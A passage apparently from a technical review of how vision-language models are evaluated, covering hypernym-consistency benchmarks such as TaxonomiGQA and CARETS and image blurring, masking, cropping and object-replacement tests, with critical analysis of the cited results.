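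Each question comes with four negative versions, which ask about things that are neither in the scene nor in the chain, so the correct answer is always "no". For the dog on the surfing board, a negative version might ask about fruits. The question and its four negatives form one item, and a model gets credit only if it answers all five correctly, so a model that always answers "yes" scores zero. There are 9,334 original items and 20,270 with a hypernym, or 148,020 questions in all.

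Suppose a model gets the items for "dog", "canine", "mammal" and "animal" right, but fails on "vertebrate". TaxonomiGQA has three measures, which treat this chain differently:

- Overall accuracy is the share of all items that the model gets right. The chain contributes four out of five.
- Conditional accuracy covers only the hypernym items, and only where the model got the original item right. The chain contributes three out of four. If the model had failed on "dog", the chain would not count at all.
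- Hierarchical consistency is the share of chains in which every item is right. The chain contributes nothing.

Hierarchical consistency is harder to achieve on longer chains. A model that gets each item right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get every item right in 77% of five-item chains.

The negatives don't guard against a model that always answers "no". In about 40% of the items, the correct answer to the main question is also "no", so such a model would get an overall accuracy of about 40% and a conditional accuracy of 100%. None of the vision-language models did this, since they answered 89% to 99% of the original questions correctly, but conditional accuracy can be misleading when reported alone.

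### Having knowledge and using it

In six of the seven pairs, the vision-language model did better than the language model it was built from, even though the test contains no pictures. The exception was LLaVA-1.5, which is built on Vicuna. Some of the models had trained on GQA, so Qin and colleagues also asked the questions without the scene descriptions. Accuracy fell to between 49% and 60%, close to chance, so the models had not simply memorised the answers.

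Training on pictures might have given the models more taxonomic knowledge, or helped them use what they already had. To test for the knowledge itself, the researchers asked questions such as "Is it true that a cat is an animal?", again with four negatives each. The two models in each pair did about equally well, except for Llama 3.1 and its vision-language version. The researchers also measured how similar each model's internal representations of different nouns were to one another. These patterns of similarity were almost the same within each pair, with correlations of at least 0.95.

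They then looked for a difference in use, but only in the two Qwen2.5 models. They compared the internal representation of "dog" in the description with that of "mammal" in the question. When "dog" was closer to "mammal" than to any of the unrelated words, the models were generally more likely to answer correctly, and this link was often stronger in the vision-language model. The vision-language model's representations of whole questions also separated true hypernyms from unrelated words more cleanly.

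From this they conclude that training on pictures improves the use of taxonomic knowledge but leaves the knowledge largely unchanged. The claim that the knowledge is largely unchanged has better support, because it rests on all seven pairs. The evidence for improved use comes from one pair and is a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge. That correlation became much weaker when they compared "mammal" with the average of the unrelated words instead of the closest one.

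They suggest that pictures help most when the members of a category look alike, as horses and other equines do. Visual similarity predicted Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on hypernym questions, with an estimated effect of 0.52 (standard error 0.19). For the text-only model, the estimate was 0.23 (standard error 0.17). Given these standard errors, the difference between the models could be due to chance.

### What a text-only test leaves out

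The description in TaxonomiGQA gives the model the word "dog". With a photograph, the model has to recognise the dog or at least see that there is an animal. When Qin and colleagues gave the same seven vision-language models the original questions with photographs, accuracy was 63% to 87%, compared with 89% to 99% with the descriptions. Gaps in the annotations, as well as poor vision, may explain some of the difference. The scene graph supplies both the description and the correct answer, so an object that the annotators overlooked can cause an error only when the model sees the photograph. The comparison also left out the hypernym questions, so it doesn't show whether general words are harder with pictures.

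In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a model can apply what it has learned from text to pictures. They connected an image encoder trained without text to a small Qwen3 language model, and trained only the connection. The training questions taught the model to recognise specific things such as sparrows and koalas. In the strictest version of the experiment, the training data never paired a picture with the correct general word.

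The model still did better than chance when asked whether new pictures of sparrows contained a bird. Only the language model could have supplied the link between "sparrow" and "bird". In a separate test without pictures, the two Qwen3 models scored 78.5 and 88.5 out of 100 on questions about which things belong to which category. Always giving the more common answer would score 46.7.

Knowledge from text carried over to pictures only when the pictures in a category resembled one another. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the labels, so that the model might learn to call hummus a "cardinal" and a bandage a "parrot". Performance fell to chance, although a model that applied the rule "cardinals and parrots are birds" should have reported birds in pictures of hummus and bandages. When the researchers swapped labels only within a category, so that eagles became "cardinals", the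 model could still generalise.

### Right species, wrong group

A model that can name a species should be able to name the larger groups it belongs to. Biologists sort living things into nested ranks, from broad to narrow: phylum, class, order, family, genus and species. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), the average accuracy of 18 models fell from 73% for the phylum to 12% for the scientific name of the species. Accuracy on the broad ranks overstates the models' ability, because a rule that ignored the image could get about half of the phyla right. Nine of the 18 models did better on the order than on the class, even though an organism's order determines its class.

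In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) studied such inconsistencies with about a million multiple-choice questions. Each question shows a picture, asks for its category at one level and offers four options from that level. The three wrong options are those an image-text encoder rates as most similar to the picture. In one example, a model recognised an anemone fish but misidentified some of the wider groups it belongs to.

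The table shows how often two of the models chose the most specific name correctly, and how often they were right at every level.

| Taxonomy | GPT-4o, specific name | GPT-4o, every level | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, specific name | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, every level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 87% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Animals | 64% | 43% | 54% | 36% |
| Plants | 63% | 36% | 55% | 33% |
| Man-made objects | 86% | 28% | 86% | 21% |

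GPT-4o is an old model, but newer models don't always do better. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 32% on animals at every level, no better than the older Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and it did worse than that model on plants, scoring 19%.

Lucky guesses explain part of the gap. With four options, a model that doesn't recognise a plant still has a 25% chance of picking its species, but it will probably go wrong at some other level. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (He, Tan and Peng, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-2B chose the right species for 30.2% of plants and was right at every level for 6.5%. A model that recognised 7% of the plants and guessed the rest would also get about 30% of the species right, so guessing could account for nearly all of this gap. By the same calculation, guessing would account for about 12 points of GPT-4o's 27-point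 gap on plants.

Guessing can't explain everything, though. When Tan and colleagues replaced the similar wrong options with random ones, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the right species for 94% of plants but was right at every level for only 70%. With species accuracy at 94%, lucky guesses would account for only about 2 points of that 24-point gap.

The results for man-made objects are the least reliable. Unlike biological ranks, WordNet's middle categories for objects are vague and often overlap. For this reason, Li, Zheng and Ling (2026) left questions about objects out of their tests in *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning*. They give the example of a desktop computer with the options "machine", "electronic device" and "electronic equipment", of which only "machine" counts as correct. Tan and colleagues corrected many errors in WordNet, such as its classification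 of the indigo bunting as a finch, but they also describe the object categories as vague and add that many of the photographs contain several objects.

Question format also has a large effect. For bird pictures, Tan and colleagues split each four-option question into four yes/no questions and counted a level as correct only if the model answered all four correctly. The share of pictures that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got right at every level fell from 44% to 16%. Multiple-choice scores may therefore overstate how well a model would do on yes/no hypernym questions like those in *CARETS*.

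If a question has no answer options, a model may choose its own level of detail and call a Norway spruce a "conifer". That answer is correct but vague, so Snæbjarnarson and colleagues score correctness and detail separately. They list the categories from the top of the taxonomy down to the model's answer, and from the top down to the true label. Hierarchical precision is the share of the model's path that is also on the true path, and hierarchical recall is the share of the true path that is also on the model's path. For a picture of a train, "a mode of transport" has a precision of 1.00, because nothing in it is wrong, and a recall of 0.75.

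### Is the language model the bottleneck?

Tan and colleagues argue that open vision-language models fail at these tasks because their language models haven't learned the taxonomies. To test this, they replaced each picture with the species' name and asked the same questions in text. The table compares the text and picture results. It counts picture results only when the model identified the species correctly, so both columns show how well a model places a species in the taxonomy once it has identified it or been given its name. The picture figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B come from Li and colleagues.

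| Model and taxonomy | Every level right, given the species name in text | Every level right, after choosing the right species from a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, birds | 64% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, animals | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, plants | 64% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, birds | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, animals | 97% | 67% |
| GPT-4o, plants | 97% | 56% |

For birds and animals, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did about as badly when given a species' name as when given a picture, which supports the argument. For plants, there was a 20-point gap, which lucky guesses or the pictures themselves may explain. GPT-4o could classify nearly every species from its name but still made many mistakes with pictures of animals and plants, so Tan and colleagues limit their claim to open models.

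The models also did better with pictures on the taxonomies where they did better in text. For the four smaller open models, the correlation across five taxonomies was between 0.86 and 0.91. This is only weak evidence that language ability is the bottleneck, because some taxonomies are harder than others in any form. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.80, even though its language ability was probably not what held it back.

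To check whether visual information was reaching the language model, the researchers trained simple classifiers on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal representations of the pictures. These classifiers identified birds and plants more accurately and consistently than the model did, so the model had received enough visual detail to do better. Classifiers trained on the language model's representations of species names were also highly consistent. The researchers infer that the language model encodes the taxonomy but can't express it. However, a classifier trained on the correct groups can learn the taxonomy from its labels, so this result doesn't prove that the language model already had the knowledge.

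Qwen2.5-VL-7B misplaced many birds even when Tan and colleagues put the complete bird taxonomy into its prompt, so missing knowledge is not the only problem. In the text-only test, adding the taxonomy raised the share of birds placed correctly at every level only from 66% to 75%. With pictures, the share fell from 44% to 33%, perhaps because the long list distracted the model from the image.

Li and colleagues found a similar failure to use available knowledge after training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write out a plant's full classification. When the model worked from the photograph alone and named the species correctly, the rest of its classification was right 79% of the time. This rose to 99.5% on the same photographs when they trained the model with the correct species name in the prompt.

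They therefore trained a version that first names the species and then uses that name to answer the question about the wider group. The training data contained only plants, but among animals whose species the model chose correctly, the share with every taxonomic level right rose from 48% to 72%. Training on plants could hardly have taught the model which family a moth belongs to, so most of this gain probably came from better use of what it already knew.

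## Blurring, masking and cropping what the question does not need

A visual obfuscation test blurs, masks or crops out parts of the image and leaves the question unchanged. The test is valid only if the question can be answered without those parts, so its validity depends on how the tester chooses them.

### The procedure in CARETS

*CARETS* automatically selects what to keep by looking up the objects mentioned in the question in the photograph's scene graph. Their boxes become the foreground, and the rest of the image becomes the background. For "Is there both a banana and a black camera in this photo?", the program keeps the boxes around the banana and the camera. Boxes must be at least 32 by 32 pixels, a size at which people can still recognise objects reliably.

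If the question asks about something that isn't in the photograph, there is no box to keep, so the program picks the boxes of one or two other objects at random. It then makes five altered versions of the image:

- Three have a blurred background. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and a number called sigma sets how far the averaging reaches. The three versions use a sigma of 3, 6 and 9.
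- One has a flat background in the average colour of GQA's training images.
- One is a crop, the smallest rectangle that contains the whole foreground.

If the correct answer is "yes", the object that makes it correct is still visible in all five. If the question offers a choice, the objects it mentions also stay visible. If the answer is "no" because the photograph contains no fork, the program can keep any part of the photograph and the answer will still be "no".

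A "no" is harder to justify from an altered image, though, because seeing one fork is enough to show that a table has a fork, but ruling one out requires seeing the whole table. Someone who sees two sharp boxes on a blurred or flat background could reasonably say that they can't tell, even though the correct answer to the original question is still "no".

Objects missing from the scene graph cause a further problem. If the annotators overlooked a fork, a model that detects it will answer "yes" for the original image and "no" once the mask covers it. Both answers are right, but the test records an inconsistency and one wrong answer.

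Even accurate boxes can leave out relevant context. Some of the suite's multiple-choice questions are about actions, such as which sport a man is playing, and the box around the man may contain his racket but not the court. Words such as "short" are also a problem, because people judge a table's height partly by the chairs around it.

### What happened to the six systems

The table shows each system's accuracy on the original and altered images, and its self-consistency over the whole test.

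| System | Original | Blur, sigma 3 | Blur, sigma 6 | Blur, sigma 9 | Flat colour | Crop | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 69.6% | 66.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% | 66.3% | 61.8% | 78.6% |
| VisualBERT | 53.8% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 53.4% | 53.3% | 52.5% | 83.8% |
| ViLBERT | 51.6% | 51.7% | 51.4% | 51.2% | 51.1% | 50.0% | 83.4% |
| MMBT | 50.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.0% | 49.2% | 81.4% |
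| BAN | 48.8% | 49.1% | 49.3% | 49.4% | 49.4% | 47.7% | 82.0% |
| CNN+LSTM | 40.3% | 39.5% | 39.2% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 40.1% | 80.0% |

*CARETS* concludes that models are slightly more robust to changes in the image than to changes in the wording. Most of the table is weak evidence for this, because five of the six systems were little more accurate than guessing. About 69% of the questions are yes/no and the rest offer two or three choices, so guessing among the possible answers would score between 45% and 50%. The weakest system, CNN+LSTM, scored below that range but was still 80% self-consistent.

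High self-consistency at such low accuracy may mean that a system made little use of the image. A system that ignored the image altogether would never have changed its answers, but each of these five changed between 16% and 20% of them. Their accuracy hardly moved because the newly correct and newly wrong answers nearly cancelled out.

LXMERT was the most accurate system and the least self-consistent, as one would expect if it used the image more than the others did. It also changed its answers more often when the image was obfuscated than on the rephrasing or hypernym tests, so the conclusion that visual changes are easier doesn't hold for it.

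The lightest blur lowered LXMERT's accuracy by 3 points, and heavier blur did not lower it further. The flat colour, which hides the background completely, was less than a point worse than the heaviest blur. If LXMERT had depended on recognising the kind of scene, its accuracy should have fallen as the scene became harder to make out.

Cropping lowered its score by 7.8 points, although a crop keeps at least as much of the original photograph as the flat colour does. Both keep the same box when there is one object, and the crop also keeps the space between objects when there are two. Missing surroundings therefore can't explain why cropping lowered the score more. The changes it makes to the object's size and position within the image are more likely causes.

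LXMERT uses a separate object detector to find regions in the image, then works from the detector's numerical description of each region. Altering the image can change which regions the detector finds, so another possibility is that some of the errors come from the detector rather than from the part of the system that interprets the question.

People were not fully consistent either. They kept the same answer on 89.0% of pairs, compared with 94.0% to 98.8% on the other three invariance tests. It would therefore be unreasonable to treat every change in a model's answer as a failure.

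Each of the following explanations for a changed answer calls for a different control:

| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The surroundings helped the model identify the object | Place the object in a fitting scene and in an unfitting one, at the same size and position |
| The tester removed something that the question needed | Ask people to answer from the altered image, and discard pairs they can't answer |
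| Cropping changed the object's size or sharpness | Enlarge and shrink the object on a constant background |
| The altered image looks unnatural | Fill the same area in several ways, at least one of them realistic |
| The mask revealed which object the question was about | Draw a circle round the object in the original image |
| An object detector found different regions | Reuse the detector's original descriptions of the regions that remain |

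### Surroundings can help or mislead

People rely heavily on context to recognise objects. A small white shape next to a keyboard is easy to identify as a computer mouse, but on a grey background it could be a bar of soap. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) found that people usually recognised objects better in a fitting scene and worse in an unfitting one. Slightly blurring the scene didn't reduce the benefit, possibly because people grasp the gist of a scene very quickly even when the details are blurred, as shown by research cited in *Resilience through Scene Context in Visual Referring Expression Generation* (2024).

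Masking the background can raise or lower a vision-language model's accuracy. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, turned everything grey except one object and asked two models to identify it from eight options. InternVL3.5-14B's accuracy fell from 91% to 76%, while LLaVA-1.5-13B's rose from 62% to 71%. The researchers suggest that the background helps InternVL recognise objects and distracts LLaVA.

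The answer options may have exaggerated InternVL's drop in accuracy. The seven wrong options were objects typical of seven other kinds of scene. If the photograph showed a kitchen, the alternatives might be things found in bathrooms or forests, so a model that recognised only the kitchen could still choose "stove". Greying out the kitchen removed that clue. A fairer test would offer other kitchen objects as alternatives.

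Vilas and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of the image region the object occupies, with and without the background. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was 0.57 for LLaVA and 0.68 for InternVL. Masking the background therefore changed how both models represented pixels that the mask had left untouched.

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that removing the background usually helped models name the central object in a photograph from a list of choices. LLaVA-NeXT was right 67.5% of the time with the original background. A plain background raised accuracy by about 5 points, and blurring the background raised it to 74.2%. They attribute the gain from blurring to removing distractions while preserving some useful context.

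Removing or blurring the background also makes it clearer which object is central. To isolate this effect, Chandhok and colleagues drew a red circle round the object and left the background unchanged. The circle raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy by 3.2 points, about half as much as blurring did. It raised InstructBLIP's by 4.8 points, slightly more than the 4.2 from blurring. Much of the benefit of obscuring a background may therefore come from indicating the object.

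The obfuscated images in *CARETS* also point to the relevant object. When a question asks whether there is a cup and the only sharp thing in the image is a cup, the alteration gives the model a hint. Any such hint would make losing the surroundings look less harmful than it is.

The strongest evidence that irrelevant surroundings can mislead a model comes from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025). They altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo or a third leg to a chicken. They then asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3, to count features such as the stripes or legs. All five models got every question right on the unaltered pictures, but they averaged 17.1% accuracy on the altered ones and usually gave the familiar number.

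Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy to 38.1% and cut the share of familiar but wrong answers from 75.7% to 35.1%. A shoe makes "three" the expected number of stripes in its logo, even though it doesn't determine the number. Other wrong answers replaced about half of the familiar ones that disappeared, so the background wasn't the only problem. For flags, boards and other drawn images, Vo and colleagues sometimes changed the background substantially instead of deleting it, which makes the cause of the improvement less certain.

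An obfuscation test built from ordinary photographs would probably have missed this weakness. When a shoe has the usual three stripes, a model can answer "three" by counting the stripes or by recognizing the shoe, with or without the background.

### Cropping changes more than the surroundings

Vision-language models usually resize an image to fit a limited resolution, so a small sign in a large photograph may become unreadable. Cropping around the sign makes it fill more of the input. A test that crops an image therefore both removes context and adds detail, and these effects can work against each other.

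In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) gave each model a crop along with the full image. The context was still available, so any improvement had to come from the closer view. Their questions were about text in photographs, grouped by how much of the image the text took up.

| Model | Text under 0.5% of the image: full image | Full image and crop | Text 5% or more of the image: full image | Full image and crop |
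|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 21.8% | 69.6% | 45.3% | 53.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4% | 70.0% | 50.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 75.6% | 69.2% | 71.7% |

The crops helped most when the text was small. The four open models in the study attended more to the relevant part of the image even when they answered wrongly, which suggests that they had located the text but couldn't read it. However, the crops came from boxes around the correct answer, so they also gave the models its location.

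The benefit of cropping depends on the question. When the researchers let LLaVA-1.5 choose its own crops, its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 62.3% on V*, a benchmark about small details in very large photographs, but only from 60.5% to 61.0% on GQA, the dataset behind *CARETS*. Cropping also did little for questions about counting or relations between objects, since a single crop shows only one region. *LookWise* (2026) adds that forcing a model to crop can cause wrong answers on visually simple questions.

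These results don't conflict with LXMERT's losses in *CARETS*, because LXMERT received the crop in place of the full image. Most *CARETS* questions also concern whole objects, which a model can often recognise without a closer view. If a current model changes its answer after a crop, a tester has to check whether the new answer is better or worse before calling the change a weakness.

### Masks and more realistic edits

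Photographs rarely contain large grey areas with sharp edges, so a mask may cause errors simply because the training data included few such images. The mask's colour can matter too. In the experiment by Chandhok and colleagues, InstructBLIP was right 61.0% of the time with a black background and 56.1% with a white one. The same pixels were replaced in both cases, so the missing scene can't explain the difference.

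A tester can check for such effects by filling the same region in several ways. *Semantic Flip* (2026) removes the object that a question refers to, to train a system to recognise unanswerable questions. It fills the gap with grey, random noise, the image's average colour, the colour of the surrounding pixels, or inpainting, in which a program paints in plausible content. Inpainting worked best, but the simpler fills came fairly close, which suggests that the system mostly learned to notice the missing object rather than the traces of editing. An invariance test could similarly compare flip rates across the fills.

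*Towards Causal VQA* (Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, 2019) used inpainting to remove irrelevant objects from photographs. Each edit removed one kind of object that neither the question nor the answer mentioned. A long list of equivalent words was used to check for mentions, so a question about a "biker" prevented the removal of any person in the picture. Objects were also kept if they covered 10% or more of the image or overlapped too much with something the question mentioned. The paper used only questions on which all ten human annotators had given the same answer.

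The three systems Agarwal and colleagues tested changed their answers on 17.9%, 7.9% and 6.5% of the edited images. Faulty edits probably caused only a small part of these changes. The team showed three people 4,960 edited images on which at least one system had switched between a right and a wrong answer. For 91% of these images, all three people agreed that the recorded answer was still correct.

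Many of the switches were improvements. The least stable system went from right to wrong on 7.4% of the images and from wrong to right on 6.9%. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the improvements show the system had been relying on the removed object, because a random change would rarely hit the right answer among 3,000 possibilities. This argument underestimates the role of chance, because switching from a wrong "yes" to "no" on a yes/no question is always an improvement, and on other questions the right answer may already have scored just below the wrong one.

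The size of the removed object made little difference. For the least stable system, the rate of right-to-wrong switches was about 7% when the object covered less than 1% of the image and 8.7% when it covered 9% to 10%. Some of the switches may therefore have come from the editing itself. Repainting an equally large patch of empty wall or sky would give a baseline for switches caused by editing.

The method also assumes that an object is irrelevant if neither the question nor the answer mentions it. In one example, the program removed the ball from a football pitch, and all three systems changed their answer about the sport to tennis. The ball was relevant to the question, although a person could still identify the sport from the pitch and the players.

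Newer editing methods have stricter rules about which objects to remove. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) accepts an object only if it covers 1.5% to 20% of the image, barely overlaps with others and isn't close to the edge. It also excludes photographs with more than ten annotated objects. These rules make clean edits more likely, but they favour uncluttered scenes, so a model that does well on the edited images may still do poorly on cluttered ones.

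A tester can also add surroundings. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses outpainting to extend photographs beyond their original borders. This keeps every original pixel, but the new area may contain another copy of the object being asked about, which would change the answer to "How many dogs are there?" A vision-language model therefore counts the objects in each extended image and rejects the image if there are more than in the original. A second check rejects images that are obviously artificial.

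### Object size as a test case: *Ill-Posed by Design*

In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) combined several of these controls in tests of 12 open models with 3 billion to 397 billion parameters. They photographed 70 everyday scenes, measured the objects with a tape measure and asked 331 questions such as "How tall is this microwave?" An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true value.

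They chose this task because a single photograph doesn't determine the answer. A small microwave close to the camera can look the same as a large one further away, so a model has to combine weak clues, such as the usual size of microwaves and the objects nearby. In an ordinary recognition task, several clues may each be enough to identify the object, so removing one may leave the answer unchanged even if the model normally uses it.

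The altered images had a grey background and showed only the object, the object with a 50-pixel ring of its surroundings, or a random rectangle with the same area as the object. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models.

| Model | No image | Full image | Object only | Object and ring | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 20.8% | 30.7% | 33.0% | 31.6% | 17.0% |
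| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.8% | 30.4% | 23.7% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 19.0% | 19.6% | 25.2% | 22.4% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.7% | 21.1% | 14.2% | 18.1% | 5.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 10.9% | 16.1% | 10.6% | 17.3% | 10.6% |

Four of the 12 models did 2 to 6 points better without the surroundings, and eight did 3 to 9 points worse. These results lean against the suggestion by Meivar and colleagues, who point to the models that improved, that clutter distracts models at least as often as it helps them. Adding the ring gave a statistically clear improvement for five models. The ring may have helped by showing nearby objects, but it would also have restored any edges of the object that the mask had cut off.

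The grey background could itself lower accuracy. Qwen3.5-397B got 4.8% of the questions right with a completely grey image and 24.8% with no image. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 10.3% and 20.8%. Grey is therefore not a neutral way to remove information, at least for these two models. It is safer to compare the object-only image with the random rectangle, which is also mostly grey, than with the full photograph. On that comparison, six of the 12 models clearly benefited from seeing the object, and Qwen3-VL-235B gained the most.

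To isolate the effect of size, Meivar and colleagues kept the grey background and scaled the object to 1.4 or 0.6 times its original size. Enlarging it left the typical estimate unchanged for all 12 models and moved their accuracy by less than 4 points. Shrinking it lowered the accuracy of five models by about 3 to 6 points. Only two of the 12, Gemma3-4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, consistently gave smaller estimates for the smaller picture. For the other three that lost accuracy, shrinking the object seems to have disrupted the estimates without pushing them in one direction.

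If these results carry over to simpler questions, a crop that enlarges the object should do current models little harm, and LXMERT's large loss from cropping may be specific to older systems. However, estimating centimetres is very different from naming a colour, and none of the 12 models got more than a third of the questions right. ChatGPT 5.5 got 36.9% right from the text of the questions alone.

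Clues that support the same answer also make stable answers hard to interpret. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred entire images, including the objects the questions were about, in seven steps, until not even the outlines of objects were recognisable. On RePOPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, about half of the answers stayed the same at every step, and more than 90% of those were correct. If an answer stays the same when the whole image is that blurred, then getting the same answer when only the background is blurred is no evidence that the model used the foreground.

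## Removing the evidence the answer depends on

An obfuscation test hides parts of an image that aren't needed to answer the question, so the model's answer should stay the same. The opposite test hides or replaces the part that is needed, so an unchanged answer may be a failure.

Suppose a photograph shows a boy on a baseball field with a glove on one hand, and the question is "Is there a baseball glove in the image?" A grounded model, meaning one whose answers depend on the relevant part of the image, should respond differently to each of these changes:

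| Change to the photograph | Correct answer | What a grounded model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the trees behind the boy | Yes | Keep its answer |
| Replace the glove with a book | No | Change its answer |
| Cover the glove with a black box | Unclear, though the scene makes a glove likely | Lower its confidence or say it can't tell |
| Blur everything beyond recognition | Unclear | Decline to answer |

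Replacing the glove creates a directional test, because the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no". Covering it creates neither a directional test nor an invariance test, because the image no longer shows enough to determine the answer. If the model still answers "yes", it could be guessing sensibly or not using the image.

Tests that cover things up are only informative when the original answer is "yes", because a correct "no" stays correct whatever the tester covers.

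### Guessing, hesitating and declining

Whether a model should guess depends on how much the rest of the image reveals. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred single elements of charts from scientific papers. Some elements could be worked out from context, such as a missing number on a regular axis, and the model should infer these. For others, such as the name of one category, it should say that it can't read the label.

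When asked about the unrecoverable elements, Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the problem in 71% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 8%. None of the other six models exceeded 19%. GPT-5.2 read one blurred label, "Academic Funding", as "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the chart. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 described intact charts almost equally well, so reading ability can't explain the gap between them.

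Models seem less likely to decline a question when only part of the evidence is missing than when all of it is. *LegendBench* (2026) asks questions that require a figure's legend. Qwen3.5-27B sometimes declined to answer when the whole legend was missing, but almost never when only the entry it needed was hidden. A model can also detect that evidence is missing and still answer. In *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026), models' internal representations distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions, yet the models declined only 11.4% of the unanswerable ones when asked to answer directly.

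A model can also keep its answer but become less confident in it. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) masked the region relevant to the question and measured InstructBLIP's confidence in its original answer. Confidence fell by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 when a random region of the same size was masked. But the size of the fall didn't indicate whether the question could be answered from the image. A fall in confidence therefore shows that the model used the region, but not that the region contained the answer.

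### Hiding or replacing the object

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on three benchmarks: 300 questions from POPE, which asks whether an object is present, about 1,150 from A-OKVQA, which also requires general knowledge, and about 2,370 from MME, which covers a range of visual skills. They began by damaging the whole image. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the seven models.

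| Image | POPE | A-OKVQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94–98% | 77–90% | 79–92% |
| Half black | 85–89% | 69–79% | 71–86% |
| Three quarters black | 76–81% | 64–72% | 66–81% |
| Half random noise | 78–93% | 69–78% | 74–85% |
| Three quarters random noise | 54–75% | 64–73% | 71–81% |
| All black | 50–57% | 38–51% | 50–56% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls much less than the damage would suggest, but on POPE the drops are larger than they look. Guessing scores 50%, so when blacking out three quarters of the image lowers average accuracy from 96% to 78%, the models lose more than a third of their advantage over guessing. Including questions whose answer is "no" also hides much of the effect. In a run with an added "unknown" option, the same damage cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 95% to 58% on questions about objects that were present, but only from 99% to 96% on questions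 about absent ones.

They then edited only the part of the image showing the object named in the question. They blacked out its exact shape, covered it with a black box, or used an image editor to replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often the models still said the object was there in POPE photographs that originally contained it.

| Model | Original | Outline blackened | Black box | Object replaced |
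|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Molmo-7B | 94% | 67% | 46% | not reported |

The high figures for blackened outlines are weak evidence of a failure, because a glove-shaped black patch still looks like a glove. A black box removes the outline, but "yes" can still be a reasonable guess. Replacing the object gives the clearest result, because "yes" is then wrong. The six models tested still answered "yes" on 27% to 63% of the 117 edited photographs. All six did so less often than with the black box, so the replacement object did affect their answers.

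The models' confidence changed more than their answers did, so a test that records only the final answers misses most of the effect. The average margin between "yes" and "no" fell from 4.56 to 2.20 when the outline was black, 1.14 with a box and 1.05 after a replacement.

Scoring can also penalise a model for declining to answer. When the images were three quarters noise and "unknown" was an option, Gemma3-12B chose "unknown" for 78% of the POPE questions and Qwen3-VL-32B for 81%. Their accuracy fell to 13% and 15%, because "unknown" counted as wrong. LLaVA never chose "unknown" and scored 74%.

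### Blurring the image step by step

Zhou and colleagues ran their seven-step blur test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, using twelve benchmarks. They counted an answer as stable only if it was the same at every step. On average across the benchmarks, 32.2% of the 3B model's answers were stable, compared with 28.7% of the 7B model's and 48.1% of LLaVA's. Overall accuracy fell by 12 to 28 percentage points, but the stable answers were at least as accurate as each model's answers to the original images.

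This rule excludes most lucky guesses but not default answers. On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but the half of the answers that didn't change were mostly correct. A model that said "no" whenever it couldn't make out the object would produce similar figures, because its original "no" answers would stay the same and mostly be right, while its "yes" answers would change. Such a model would be responding to the blur, so the RePOPE result is poor evidence that models ignore the image.

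A text-only control suggests that the strongest blur left the models with very little usable visual information. The table pools 42,078 questions from the twelve benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, original image | Strongest blur | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.0% | 37.2% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.1% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.7% | 34.8% | 34.2% |

The models did about as well with no image as with a heavily blurred one. Most of their correct answers on the blurred images therefore probably came from clues in the question, default answers or chance, rather than from the rough shapes and colours still visible.

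### Evidence that reaches the answer late
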